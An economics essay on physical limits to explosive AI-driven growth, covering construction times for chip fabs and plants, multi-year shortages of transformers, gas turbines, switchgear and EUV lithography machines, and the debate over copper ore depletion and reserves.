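TSMC's first Arizona fab and its Kumamoto fab both received their first tools about 20 months after construction began. Volume production started about a year later in Kumamoto and two years later in Arizona. TSMC blamed the delay in Arizona on a shortage of workers skilled in installing tools and sent technicians from Taiwan. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Arizona, because that fab makes far more advanced chips and its building was unfinished when the first tools arrived.

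TSMC's second Arizona fab will have taken about five years, longer than the work required. The company completed the structure in 2025, at least nine months before it planned to bring in tools. It had delayed the start of production from 2026 to 2028, then moved it up to 2027 when American customers asked for more chips, according to Focus Taiwan (2026).

TSMC plans to build faster in Taiwan. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reported in October that the new fab should start production in the first half of 2028, at most 20 months later. The site already has similar fabs and experienced crews. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026 without giving a production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

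### Construction's poor record

Output per worker has risen in most industries, but apparently not in US construction. In *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (2023), the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that value added per construction worker, adjusted for inflation, was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Output per worker in the whole economy roughly doubled over the same period.

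This result could be a statistical error, because buildings differ so much that it is hard to tell whether a higher price reflects inflation or a better building. Goolsbee and Syverson also counted the homes built per worker, which needs no price index, and found that this had stagnated or fallen too. But homes have become larger and better equipped, so a count understates the output. Leo Sveikauskas and colleagues at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2018) used separate price indexes for different kinds of building and found that productivity in industrial construction, which includes factories, grew about 5% a year between 2006 and 2016.

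Even the more pessimistic estimate measures hours of work rather than how long construction takes. A builder with low productivity can still finish quickly by hiring more people, and robots could supply that extra labour cheaply. But fifty years of new tools and computers did little to improve American home building, so better technology may not speed up construction by itself.

Large projects also tend to exceed their budgets and schedules. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has collected data on more than 16,000 projects, and in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5% met both targets. The average cost overrun was 120% for nuclear power stations, 16% for fossil-fuel power stations and 1% for solar farms. Flyvbjerg attributes the difference largely to repetition, since crews building a solar farm install thousands of identical panels.

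Flyvbjerg compares final costs with the estimate at the time of the decision to build. Peter Love and other critics argue that projects often grow after that decision, so part of the overrun pays for a bigger project. Much of the data is also private, so it is hard to check. And an overrun measures the quality of a forecast more than the speed of construction. A plant that was planned to take two years and takes three is late, but it is still built faster than one that takes five years as planned.

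### Steps that more workers can't shorten

Some steps depend on chemistry, heat or repeated trials, and adding people barely affects them. The durations below are typical of current practice.

| Step | Typical duration | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete hardening to its rated strength | 28 days, with about two-thirds reached in 7 | Heat, faster cement, or parts cast elsewhere |
| Soft ground settling under a temporary load | Months to over a year | Drains in the soil, or piles driven to firm ground |
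| Drying and heating a blast furnace's brick lining | 1–2 weeks | Very little, since fast heating cracks the bricks |
| Heating a new set of coke ovens | 2–3 months | Very little, for the same reason |
| Conditioning the catalyst in an ammonia plant | 3–7 days | Catalyst treated in advance |
| Testing a nuclear reactor after loading fuel | 6–9 months | Repeating a proven design |
| Improving the yield of a chip fab | 1–2 years | Copying the settings of a working fab |

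Apart from waiting for soft ground to settle, the steps that apply to a steel mill each take three months or less, so they explain only part of the two or more years it takes to build one. They also overlap with other work. For example, builders can usually remove the moulds from a concrete wall after a day or two and carry on while it hardens.

Reactor testing and yield improvement take much longer because operators have to find out whether a complicated plant behaves as expected. AI might reduce the number of trials they need, but each trial still takes time. A fault that takes three months to develop won't appear in a one-month trial.

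### Prefabrication and night shifts

Builders have gone much faster when they worked round the clock or made large parts of a building elsewhere. In 2015 the Chinese company Broad put up a 57-storey tower in Changsha in 19 working days. It had spent the previous four and a half months making the 2,736 modules in a factory. Prefabrication moves work to a factory, where it can be done while other crews prepare the ground.

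Modular construction has also worked for complicated plants. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Japan, builders assembled large sections of the reactor building on the ground and lifted them into place with a very large crane. The new reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, also used modules, but the factory in Louisiana delivered them late and with defects. The first of the new Vogtle reactors took ten years from first concrete to commercial operation.

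Night shifts can save a lot of time where labour is the limit. There are 168 hours in a week, so a crew that works 40 of them leaves the site idle three-quarters of the time. Suppose a plant takes 20 months on that schedule, including four months of hardening, drying and testing that can't overlap with other work. Crews working day and night at the same hourly pace could do the other 16 months of work in just under four, so the plant would open after about eight months. Tesla's Shanghai plant took only slightly longer than that to reach trial production. But builders at Kumamoto also worked round the clock, and their fab still took 20 months to build, followed by a year of tool installation and testing.

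Build times like these would slow the economy in the earlier example, which would double every year if capital started producing as soon as it was paid for. If every plant took ten months to build, with spending spread evenly, money would be spent an average of five months before the plant started producing, and the economy would double every 15 months. If every plant took ten years, as the Vogtle reactor did, the economy would double about every three years.

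A fab on the Kumamoto schedule takes 32 months to build, but most of the money is spent on tools that arrive in the last year. If the building accounts for a quarter of the cost, the average dollar is spent about 14 or 15 months before the fab is finished. An economy made up entirely of such fabs would double every 20 months. If the fabs then ran at half their planned output for a year while yields improved, the doubling time would rise to just under two years.

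## Shortages of transformers, turbines, switchgear and lithography tools

Build times for factories and fabs hold only if equipment arrives on time, and during the 2020s it often arrived late. Utilities were renewing old grids and connecting wind and solar farms, chipmakers expanded after the pandemic, and from about 2023 AI companies began ordering data centers that each use as much electricity as a city. Demand for several kinds of equipment jumped within a few years, while the methods for making it changed little. The shortages are therefore a natural experiment in how quickly makers of capital goods (the machines and structures that other producers use) can respond to a surge in orders.

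### Transformers

A transformer changes the voltage of electricity. Power stations use transformers to raise the voltage so that current can travel long distances with small losses, and substations use them to lower it. A transformer has two copper coils around a steel core. Alternating current in the first coil magnetises the core, and the changing magnetism drives a current in the second. If the second coil has ten times as many turns as the first, the voltage rises tenfold.

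The largest transformers weigh hundreds of tonnes, and most are custom designs. The main makers are Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova and several Korean and Chinese companies.

Transformer makers cannot easily get more of two inputs, specialized steel and skilled labor. The core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, whose aligned crystals let its magnetism reverse 100 or 120 times a second with little energy loss. Few mills make it, and the United States has only one producer, Cleveland-Cliffs. Skilled workers wind much of the copper in the coils by hand. A badly placed turn can destroy the transformer years later, so new winders need long training.

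The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that the average American wait for a power transformer rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 128 weeks in mid-2025. Prices rose 77% between 2019 and 2025, while demand more than doubled. The IEA reported in 2025 that the largest units could take up to four years to arrive. The wait in Europe is up to 100 weeks, according to Boston Consulting Group figures in Reuters' *How Big Tech’s $630b AI splurge will fall short*.

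The shortage of electrical steel was partly due to trade policy. In December 2025, while American utilities were waiting more than two years for transformers, the German steelmaker thyssenkrupp temporarily stopped making electrical steel at two European plants and blamed cheap imports. Chinese transformer manufacturers also had room to expand production. The value of China's transformer exports rose by about a third in 2025, though higher prices account for some of the increase. Security concerns have made American utilities reluctant to buy Chinese transformers, so the global shortage was less severe than the American figures suggest.

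### Switchgear

Switchgear is the equipment that connects and disconnects circuits. Its most important part is the circuit breaker, which has to cut off tens of thousands of amperes within a fraction of a second during a fault. When the breaker's contacts separate, current keeps flowing across the gap as an arc. Breakers put the arc out in a vacuum or an insulating gas.

Schneider Electric, ABB, Siemens, Eaton and Hitachi Energy are among the largest makers of switchgear. The industry is short of the sealed chambers in which a breaker's contacts separate, and of technicians to wire and test each cabinet. Wood Mackenzie reported waits of nearly three years for high-voltage breakers at the end of 2023. Simpler, medium-voltage switchgear typically took about a year to arrive, roughly twice as long as before the pandemic. American producer prices for switchgear rose by roughly half between 2020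 and 2025.

Few companies publish how much switchgear they make, so output has to be estimated from revenue, which can be misleading. S&P Global (2026) expected revenue at GE Vernova's electrification division, which makes transformers, switchgear and substations, to rise 44% in 2026 to $13.9 billion. Much of that increase comes from buying Prolec GE, whose existing transformer production adds to the division's revenue but not to total supply. The division's backlog was expected to grow 31%, to about $45.3 billion, or more than three years of revenue.

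### Gas turbines

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and lets the hot gas spin rows of blades that drive a generator. In the largest machines, the gas is above 1,500 °C when it reaches the first blades, hotter than the melting point of their nickel alloy. The blades survive because cool air flows through channels inside them and a ceramic coating shields the outside.

Only a few foundries can cast such blades. They pour the metal into a ceramic mould, then draw the mould slowly out of a furnace so that the crystals line up along the blade or a single crystal fills it. Two American companies, Precision Castparts and Howmet, dominate this work. They also supply jet engine makers, which have long backlogs.

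GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries build most of the world's large turbines. Around 2020, a buyer could typically get one within two years. Jaffe (2026), in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*, reports that the wait at Siemens Energy was about three years and that GE Vernova had already sold more than half of its 2031 production.

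GE Vernova had about 47 gigawatts (GW) of turbines under contract at the start of 2025. By the end of September 2026 it had 122 GW (GE Vernova, 2026). The total grew by 16 GW in the second quarter of 2026 but only 6 GW in the third. Siemens Energy's backlog was 69 GW in June (Utility Dive, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*, 2026), and Mitsubishi's backlog of large-frame turbines reached 35 GW (Utility Dive, *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*, 2026).

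The GE Vernova figure overstates firm demand. Of the 116 GW under contract in June, 63 GW were reservations, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). Customers pay for a reservation to hold a place in the production schedule. A developer unsure of getting a turbine can reserve places with more than one maker and later drop some.

GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). Siemens Energy told investors that customers pay extra for early delivery and that the market was "supply-constrained rather than demand-constrained", according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026).

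### Why turbine makers were slow to expand

Turbine makers had been through two busts. One followed a boom in American gas power stations, when developers completed about 25 GW in 2000 and nearly 60 GW in 2002. Electricity prices fell, the energy trader Enron collapsed and lenders withdrew. By 2005 completions were down to about 15 GW, and manufacturers had lost orders they had expanded to fill.

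The second bust came in the 2010s, as solar and wind power became cheap. In 2017 Siemens estimated that the world's manufacturers could build about 400 large turbines a year, but that demand would be about 110. That autumn Siemens and General Electric together announced almost 19,000 job cuts, mostly in their power businesses. Some of the growth in output since then has only restored capacity the industry had lost.

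This history makes waiting a reasonable choice. Suppose a new factory costs $500 million, takes two years to build and earns $100 million a year while demand is high. It needs five good years after it opens to recover its cost, so the owner has to be confident about demand seven years ahead. An owner who doesn't build still earns more as prices rise. With only three large suppliers, each also knows that expanding would push prices down.

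GE Vernova isn't short of money. It returned $5.7 billion to shareholders in the first nine months of 2026 and ended September with $16.8 billion in cash. It has expanded mainly by adding machines to its existing factories, and had installed about 325 by mid-2026. According to Jaffe, an analyst at the bank BNP Paribas said that GE Vernova's largest planned expansion would depend on firm orders in the years ahead. Mitsubishi's finance chief, Hiroshi Nishio, told investors that doubling capacity did not mean the company would immediately try to double its orders.

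Manufacturers have nevertheless become more confident. In June 2026, Siemens Energy raised its forecast for the world market from 90–100 GW a year to 110–120 GW. In November, its executives said that high demand for gas turbines could last until 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). The table lists expansions of turbine and transformer production. GE Vernova's dates come from its second-quarter 2026 results.

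| Company | Expansion | Planned date |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | Turbine output from 20 GW a year to 24 GW | 2028 |
| GE Vernova | Turbine output to 30 GW a year | 2030 |
| Mitsubishi | Turbine capacity to twice its 2024 level | About 2027 |
| Siemens Energy | Capacity for another 15 medium-sized turbines, after adding about 30 | No date announced |
| Siemens Energy | Transformer capacity up 50% | 2030 |
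| Hitachi Energy | New plant for large transformers in Virginia | 2028 |
| Hyosung | Transformer capacity in Memphis up by more than 50% | 2028 |

Siemens Energy's transformer expansion includes €220 million for its factory in Nuremberg. Companies have also cancelled projects. Cleveland-Cliffs announced a $150 million transformer plant in West Virginia in 2024, during the shortage, but dropped it in 2025 after its partner withdrew.

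### Lithography tools

Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuit patterns with light. The smallest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes machines that use it.

In an EUV machine, a laser from the German company Trumpf hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second and turns them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the light travels through a vacuum and bounces off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so about 2% (0.7^11) is left after 11 reflections.

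The German company Zeiss makes all of these mirrors. It coats each one with dozens of layers, each a few nanometres thick, and polishes it so precisely that if the mirror were as big as Germany, its largest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre high. Zeiss alternates between polishing and measuring for months, using instruments it had to develop itself. To make more mirrors, it needs more of those instruments, more vacuum chambers and more trained opticians. ASML also buys parts from thousands of other suppliers. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, and a shortage at any supplier can delay it.

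ASML's annual reports give the number of EUV machines it sold.

| Year | EUV machines sold |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 31 |
| 2021 | 42 |
| 2022 | 40 |
| 2023 | 53 |
| 2024 | 44 |
| 2025 | 48 |

Sales grew about 9% a year over the period. The dip in 2022 is partly an accounting effect. ASML had begun shipping machines before their final factory tests so that customers would get them sooner, and it counted many of those machines as sales only in 2023.

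In 2022, ASML planned to be able to make 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026. It sold barely half that many in 2025. Sales had fallen in 2024 because some chipmakers postponed new fabs, so the supply of machines was not always the limit. Demand then recovered sharply, and ASML took a record €13.2 billion of orders in the last quarter of 2025. Its total backlog at the end of that year, about €39 billion, was still slightly smaller than at the end of 2022.

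The total capacity of the machines sold has grown faster than their number, because newer models work faster. ASML's current standard model exposes about 220 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for the model it introduced in 2021. If all 48 machines sold in 2025 were of the newer type, they could print as many wafers as 66 of the older ones. The average price rose from about €144 million in 2020 to about €240 million in 2025, partly because the machines had become more capable. ASML said in early 2026 that a brighter light source could raise the rate to 330 wafers an hour by 2030, which would increase each machine's capacity by half.

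### Ways around the queue

Some buyers accept smaller, less efficient turbines. GE Vernova took orders for 61 aeroderivative turbines in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 52 large ones. An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine adapted to drive a generator. It usually produces tens of megawatts, compared with several hundred for a large turbine. On its own, it turns about 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity. A large turbine can exceed 60% when its exhaust heat also drives a steam turbine, so the smaller one burns about 50% more fuel for the same power. Siemens Energy's investor relations chief said that for customers speed was "currently more critical than efficiency".

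Other buyers use refurbished machines. The American company ProEnergy rebuilds engine cores from retired airliners as 48-megawatt generating units. But the supply of old aircraft engines is limited, and new aeroderivative turbines need blades from the same foundries as large turbines. These workarounds therefore relieve the shortage of turbine assembly capacity more than the shortage of castings.

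About a third of the American data centers under construction rely on generating their own power, according to a McKinsey estimate quoted by Reuters. xAI did this in Memphis with rented turbines. Developers also use piston engines and fuel cells, which come from different supply chains than turbines. On-site power avoids the wait for a grid connection, but generators in the United States still take around 50 weeks to arrive.

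High prices have also attracted new suppliers. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reports that the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia is selling turbines in the United States again. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility built its first large turbine of its own design only in 2019. According to a ServerNews headline, it has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of turbines ordered by American customers.

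Solid-state transformers can help with the transformer shortage. They use power chips to do much of what a heavy core does in a conventional transformer, and GE Vernova has an order for a 6-megawatt unit from a large cloud company. But data center builders who use them have to compete with carmakers for those chips. The Chinese company SMIC has produced fairly advanced chips without EUV machines by exposing each layer several times with older tools, which takes more steps and produces more faulty chips.

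### Do backlogs limit growth?

Binder's growth model leaves these multi-year waits out. It counts only build time, which for a large power transformer Binder puts at three months.

At 20 GW a year, GE Vernova would need about six years to work through the 122 GW of turbines it has under contract, however long one turbine takes to build. If output rises on the company's schedule, it would finish in the middle of 2031, after a little under five years. Waiting in a queue ties up less of the buyer's money than a slow build, because the buyer pays much of the price as the work proceeds. A buyer who knows in 2026 that they will need a turbine in 2031 can order it that year and lose little.

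Even if a manufacturer can build each unit in three months, doubling production can take longer, because it would need more electrical steel, castings or mirrors, and their makers would need new plants. Suppose a turbine factory takes two years to expand, and a blade foundry takes two years to build and another year to prove to customers that its castings are reliable. Turbine output can double after three years if both projects start at once, or after four if the foundry's owner waits a year for the turbine maker to sign a contract.

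In October 2026, GE Vernova agreed to buy Trench, which makes bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current through a transformer's steel tank. The purchase will give GE Vernova more control over its supply of bushings, but it will not by itself increase world production of them.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* covers the expansion of equipment suppliers, but not order queues specifically. It treats the small size of today's capital-goods industries as the main constraint at the start, and finds that energy production would take roughly four years to double the first time and about half as long the second. The shortages would therefore mostly affect the first doubling.

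Turbine output has responded slowly so far. GE Vernova shipped 3 GW of turbines in the second quarter of 2026, an annual pace of 12 GW, compared with the 20 GW a year it had promised for the third quarter. Its pace over nine months appears to have been higher. Between January and September it signed contracts for 52 GW, while the total under contract rose by 39 GW. Nearly all of the 13 GW difference was presumably delivered, which is a pace of about 17 GW a year. Siemens Energy shipped 6 GW from April to June and expected to deliver 15 to 16 GW in the full year. Its orders had grown faster, from 100 turbines to 194 in a single year, according to Quartr's *Siemens Energy (ENR) Pre-close call summary* (2026).

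| Case | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Gas power stations completed in the US, 2000–2002 | About 50% | Under 2 years |
| Mitsubishi's turbine capacity, 2024–2027 (planned) | 26% | 3 years |
| GE Vernova's turbine output, 2026–2030 (planned) | 11% | 7 years |
| ASML's sales of EUV machines, 2020–2025 | 9% | 8 years |

Only the American boom of 2000 to 2002 clearly beat the 30% threshold for explosive growth, but that growth was in power stations in one country, so manufacturers could meet the demand partly by selling less elsewhere. Still, the boom shows that the 11% growth GE Vernova now plans isn't a physical maximum. Companies growing slowly today are choosing to because they remember how that boom ended.

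An automated economy might remove some of these obstacles. Robots could wind coils, and buyers with enough money could guarantee to pay for a new foundry's output whether they needed it or not. The foundry would still take time to build and prove, so its owner would have to plan further ahead than any turbine maker does now. If demand doubled every year and a foundry took three years to open, the owner would have to start building capacity for eight times today's demand.

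## Ore grades, reserves and the debate over depletion

A turbine maker short of castings can pay for another foundry, but the amount of ore in the ground is fixed. Depletion would cause problems long before the ore ran out, because poorer ore takes more equipment per tonne of metal. Economists and geologists have argued for a century about whether better technology can make up for this.

### Why reserves grow while miners use them up

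The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) defines a resource as a concentration of a mineral that companies can extract profitably now or might be able to later. Reserves are the part that they could extract profitably at the time of the estimate. A higher price, a cheaper process or more drilling can therefore turn a deposit into a reserve, and a fall in price can reverse the change.

Drilling is expensive, so a company with 30 years of proven ore gains little by looking for more. The USGS therefore describes reserves as a "working inventory". World copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Mines produced 712 million tonnes over the following decades, yet reserves had grown to 980 million by 2024. Companies must have added about 1.4 billion tonnes to reserves in that time, or 26 million a year, which is slightly more than mines now extract.

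Dividing copper reserves by yearly mine output gives 43 years. As a forecast, this is like dividing a shop's stock by its daily sales to find out when the town will run out of food. The calculation also assumes that output stays constant. If output grows at a continuous rate g, a quantity R lasts

T = ln(1 + g × R/P) / g

years, where P is present yearly output.

| Copper in the ground | Constant output | Output grows 3% a year | Output grows 30% a year |
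|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves: 0.98 billion tonnes | 43 years | 28 years | 10 years |
| All resources, including undiscovered: 5 billion tonnes | 217 years | 68 years | 15 years |
| All deposits down to 3.3 km: 89 billion tonnes | 3,900 years | 161 years | 26 years |

The second row uses the USGS assessment that Flanagan reports, with 1.5 billion tonnes of copper in identified deposits and 3.5 billion in undiscovered ones. The third uses a 2024 estimate by Kesler and Wilkinson. Philibert and Arndt doubt that miners will ever extract that much, because the usual surveys are reliable only to a depth of a few hundred metres and deep mines are hot, dangerous and expensive. At 30% growth the disagreement hardly matters, because 18 times as much copper would postpone exhaustion by only 11 years.

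Rules of thumb for how much metal can ultimately be recovered are no more reliable than reserve figures. *Can ultimate recoverable resources (URRs) be assessed* (2023) cites a United Nations panel that suggested an upper limit of 0.01% of the metal in the top kilometre of continental crust. If that rock averages 28 parts per million of copper, the limit is about 1.1 billion tonnes. Mines have already produced most of that amount, and reserves contain nearly another billion tonnes, so the two together exceed the limit.

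### The case for expecting depletion

Harold Hotelling set out the standard economic theory of depletion in *The Economics of Exhaustible Resources* (1931). A mine owner can sell a tonne of metal today and invest the profit, or leave it in the ground and sell it later. Owners as a group will sell some now and keep some for later only if the profit per tonne rises at the rate of interest. Prices then climb and consumption falls until the resource runs out or buyers switch to something else.

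In Hotelling's theory, a low price today is weak evidence of abundance. Suppose everyone knew that in 100 years copper would be scarce enough to earn its owners $10,000 a tonne above the cost of mining. At 5% interest, that would add only $67 to today's price. In an explosively growing economy, the same scarcity might arrive in 15 years, but interest rates would be much higher too. At 30%, the future scarcity would add about $110 to today's price, so it would still be hard to detect from prices.

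*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made depletion a public issue. Many people remember its table of reserve lifetimes. The table gave copper 36 years at constant use, 21 years with growing use, and 48 years with growing use and reserves five times larger, and all three periods have passed.

The book's main argument came from a computer model, World3, and did not depend on that table. In World3, each unit of resources takes more capital to extract as the stock shrinks. In the standard run, extraction eventually absorbs so much capital that investment can't replace worn-out factories, and industrial output collapses during the twenty-first century. With twice the resources, the model economy grows for longer before pollution causes the collapse.

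Graham Turner (2008) compared thirty years of data with the World3 model and found that they roughly matched its standard run. Gaya Herrington (2021) found a closer match with two other runs, one with doubled resources and one with rapid technical progress. But the runs Herrington compared barely differ before about 2020, so a good match up to then can't confirm a later collapse. World3 also lumps all resources together and has no prices to encourage exploration or saving.

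Another group of models predicts when production will peak. In 1956 the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that American oil output would peak between about 1965 and 1970. It did peak in 1970, but shale drilling took it past that level in 2018. Northey, Mohr and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling future copper ore grade decline*, modelled copper production using a detailed inventory of deposits. In their scenarios, known deposits could support rising output for at least twenty years, after which miners would need new discoveries. The weakness of such models is that the predicted peak date depends on resource estimates, which have kept growing.

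Recent exploration results give the pessimists some support. Philibert and Arndt, who are optimists, report that companies have been finding fewer deposits despite much larger budgets, and that the new ones lie deeper.

### Simon, Ehrlich and the price of metals

The economist Julian Simon argued in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) that shortages raise prices, that higher prices fund exploration and invention, and that the results usually leave people better off than before the shortage. Barnett and Morse had already found support for this in *Scarcity and Growth* (1963), using American records which showed that the labour and capital needed to produce a unit of minerals fell by more than three-quarters between the late nineteenth century and 1957.

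In 1980 Simon made a bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to cause severe shortages. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the metals cost more in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. Their combined price fell by 58%, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

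Simon was lucky with the dates. Tin was expensive in 1980 partly because a scheme run by producing and consuming countries propped up its price, and the scheme collapsed in 1985. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) repeated the bet for every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more than 60% of the time. He would have easily won a bet from 2000 to 2010, because Chinese demand raised the price of copper from about $1,800 a tonne to $7,500.

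Real metal prices showed no clear upward trend over the twentieth century, while world copper output grew more than 25-fold. Ehrlich could still have won his bet with Simon in most decades, since a few steep falls, such as the one after the First World War, cancelled out many smaller rises. Ten-year price changes mostly follow booms and recessions, so the century-long record is better evidence about depletion, and it favours Simon.

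If output grew 30% a year, it would rise 25-fold in a little over 12 years. New mines take an average of 16 years to go from discovery to production, so much of Simon's remedy would come too late unless exploration and permitting became much faster.

### What poorer copper ore costs

Copper ore averaged about 2% copper in 1900, according to Binder, four times today's 0.5%. Ignoring losses, producing a tonne of copper took 50 tonnes of ore then and takes 200 now, and it would take 400 at a grade of 0.25%. Poorer ore often has smaller mineral grains too, so mills must grind it more finely. Smelting costs don't change, because the mill turns rich and poor ore into similar concentrate.

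Over the long run, better technology has prevented the energy needed for mining and milling from rising about as fast as ore grades fell, as it would have if technology had stood still. Philibert and Arndt cite a study by Rötzer and Schmidt in which a tonne of refined copper took about 70 gigajoules to produce in 1930, when ore averaged 1.7% copper. It took 53 in 1970 and 69 in 2010, when ore averaged 0.7%. Larger open pits, better machines and more efficient power stations had offset a 2.4-fold increase in the ore needed per tonne of copper.

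Chile's recent record is worse. Cochilco's *Consumo energético de la minería del cobre al año 2024* (2025), a survey by the state copper commission covering 98% of the country's output, shows that energy use per tonne of copper rose 51.5% between 2010 and 2024, to 36.2 gigajoules. This is lower than Rötzer and Schmidt's figures partly because Chile exports much of its copper as concentrate for others to smelt. The average grade fell from 0.75% to 0.62%, which explains an increase of about 21%. Cochilco attributes the rest to deeper pits, longer truck journeys, a shift towards ores that need more grinding, and the use of seawater, which desert mines must pump uphill and often desalinate. Deeper pits are also a form of depletion, but mines need seawater because fresh water is scarce.

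| Place and period | Extra ore per tonne of copper | Change in energy per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| World, 1930–2010 | 143% | −1% |
| Chile, 2003–2013 | 33% to 40% | +12% |
| Chile, 2000–2014 | 40% | +50% |
| Chile, 2010–2024 | 21% | +51.5% |

The second row comes from *Decreasing Ore Grades in Global Metallic Mining*, by Calvo, Mudd and colleagues. Binder cites their finding that energy use rose 46% as grades fell, but copper output rose 30% over the same period, so energy per tonne, the better measure of rising costs, rose only 12%. The paper relied on company reports from selected mines, which may be why its result is so much lower than the other Chilean figures.

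The third row is from *Productivity Report of Large Copper* (2023) by CNEP, Chile's productivity commission, which also measured capital. Between 2000 and 2014, copper output rose 19% while the capital employed rose 178%. Capital per tonne of copper was therefore about 2.3 times as high, although each tonne took only 1.4 times as much ore. CNEP gives two reasons for the gap. Copper prices were so high that companies put volume ahead of efficiency, and mining investments take five to seven years to pay off, so some of the new capital was not yet producing. An economy that doubled every year or two would have both problems all the time.

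### Scarcity or better technology?

Grades fall when miners run out of rich ore, but also when a new process makes poor ore profitable. Early in the twentieth century, steam shovels and flotation (which separates copper minerals from ground rock with air bubbles) opened up porphyry deposits, huge bodies of rock with copper scattered thinly through them. These mines lowered the average grade while many richer ones were still working. Phillip Crowson (2012) found that the grade at which new porphyry mines start has barely changed in 150 years. Explorers have also continued to find rich deposits, such as Kakula in 2016.

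Mines also process poorer rock when prices are high, because it becomes worth milling. The price boom therefore caused part of the decline in Chilean ore grades between 2003 and 2013.

Prices help to separate the two explanations. Copper should get more expensive if miners are using poor ore because better ore is scarce, but not if they are using it because technology has made it economical. The technology explanation fits the twentieth century better, while the period since 2000 looks more like scarcity. By Philibert and Arndt's figures, copper now costs roughly twice as much as in the 1990s after inflation, and Chile's mines need more energy and capital per tonne. But a surge in demand would have had much the same effect if new mines didn't open fast enough to meet it.

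Copper rose above $13,000 a tonne in January 2026, which Fortune (2026) links to tariffs and mine disruptions. Fortune also reports an S&P Global forecast that demand will exceed supply by 10 million tonnes in 2040. Such a gap can't persist in a market, because the price would rise until buyers used less copper or mines produced more. The forecast is better read as a warning about prices and slow mine development.

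### Skinner's barrier

The geologist Brian Skinner proposed in 1976 that the cost of copper would jump at some point instead of rising smoothly. In ore, copper forms its own minerals, which a mill can separate from the rest of the rock. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms sit inside the crystals of common silicate minerals. To get them out, a plant would have to break down the whole rock chemically, which Binder estimates would take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as processing ore.

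Skinner thought that very little rock lies between these two kinds. Miners would work down to a copper grade of about 0.1% and then find almost nothing better than ordinary rock, which contains less than a tenth as much. Nickel, zinc, tin, lead and gold would follow a similar pattern, but iron and aluminium would not. The idea is plausible but unproven, because companies have little reason to analyse rock that is too poor to mine.

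### Copper for a much larger economy

Assuming today's technology, Binder estimates how much more mining capital each tonne of metal or unit of fuel would require if the world economy were two, five or ten times its present size.

| Material | Economy 2 times larger | 5 times larger | 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | under 1.4 times | under 1.4 times | up to 1.4 times |
| Copper | 1.4 times | 2 times | 3.3 times |
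| Nickel | 1.5 times | 2.5 times | under 4 times, with seabed mining |
| Coal | 1.5 times | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| Natural gas | 1.3 times | 2 times | 3–4 times |
| Oil | 2 times | 3–5 times, if oil shale is usable | not enough oil |

For copper, Binder assumes that nearly all of the 800 million tonnes mined so far are still in use and that this stock must grow in proportion to the economy. As miners work through the known deposits, the lowest ore grade they need to mine falls from 0.5% copper to 0.37% for an economy twice as large, 0.25% for one five times as large and 0.15% for one ten times as large. Dividing 0.5% by each of these grades gives the multiples in the table.

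The estimate for a doubled economy is well supported. Doubling the economy would require 800 million tonnes of new copper, and identified resources hold nearly twice that. Binder puts these resources at 2.1 billion tonnes, but Flanagan notes that 600 million of those have already been mined. The grades come from a 2008 study by Michael Gerst that covers 1.78 billion tonnes of copper. An economy five times larger would need 3.2 billion tonnes of new copper, so the 0.25% figure extrapolates well beyond Gerst's data.

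An economy ten times larger would need 7.2 billion tonnes of copper, more than the 5 billion that USGS estimates for identified and undiscovered resources combined. Binder says only that total extraction would exceed 5 billion tonnes, and warns that the extrapolation probably breaks down at this point. If two-thirds of the copper ever mined is still in use, as the International Copper Association estimates, the requirement falls to 4.8 billion tonnes, slightly below the USGS total.

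Binder's multiples could be too low even where the grades are right, since capital per tonne in Chile rose much faster than the amount of ore. They could also be too high, since technology has long been improving. A reasonable middle estimate is that copper mining capital per tonne doubles for an economy five times larger, but this could easily be wrong by half in either direction.

The rate of extraction is a tighter limit than the amount of copper. In *Estimating an upper limit for primary copper supply*, Northey, Walsh and colleagues (2026) calculated how much copper the world could produce each year if every known deposit had a working mine. They used Taylor's rule, which relates the size of a deposit to the output of its mine. The 407 deposits with proven reserves could yield 22 to 27 million tonnes a year, about as much as mines produce now. All 2,296 known deposits could yield 59 to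 69 million, at most three times present output. If demand for mined copper grew 30% a year, it would reach that level in about four years.

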